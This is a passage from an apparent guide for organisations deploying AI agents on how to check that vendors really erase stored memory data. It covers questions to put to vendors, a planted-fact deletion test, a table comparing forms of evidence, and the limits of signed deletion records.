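The EDPB recommends that organisations verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it, and praises software that automatically records deletions. If an agent could seriously affect people, the AEPD advises deployers not to rely on formal paperwork alone, but also, for example, to run tests and study incidents reported by other organisations.

Before signing a contract, a deployer can ask the vendor for:

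- a list of every place that holds memory, including indexes, history tables, logs, backups and subcontractors' systems
- the longest time that deleted data stay in each place, and the legal exceptions
- an explanation of who holds the encryption keys and how they destroy them
- the procedure for repeating deletions after restoring a backup
- permission to test deletion, or a report from an independent auditor who has done so.

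For a test, the deployer can plant an invented fact in a trial account, let the agent summarise it, delete it and ask an auditor to search the vendor's files. The forms of evidence differ in strength:

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An empty search result | The service no longer returns the item | Data on disk, derived memories and backups |
| A log entry | The software recorded a deletion at a certain time | Whether someone changed the log, and what the deletion reached |
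| A signed deletion record | Who issued the record, and that nobody has altered it since | Whether the record is true and complete |
| A test with an invented fact | Whether deletion worked in the places the auditor searched | Other places, other users' data and later versions of the software |

When a vendor signs a record with a private key, anyone with the matching public key can check that the record came from the vendor and hasn't changed. But the vendor can still sign a false or incomplete record. The key-change record that Chakraborttii and colleagues propose has the same limit.

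A signed deletion record from the vendor is worth asking for, even though no record can prove that every copy is gone. If a leftover copy turns up, the vendor can't deny what it said or when. The record should identify the deleted item by a random reference number instead of repeating its content. The deployer can then use the same number to delete the item again after restoring a backup.
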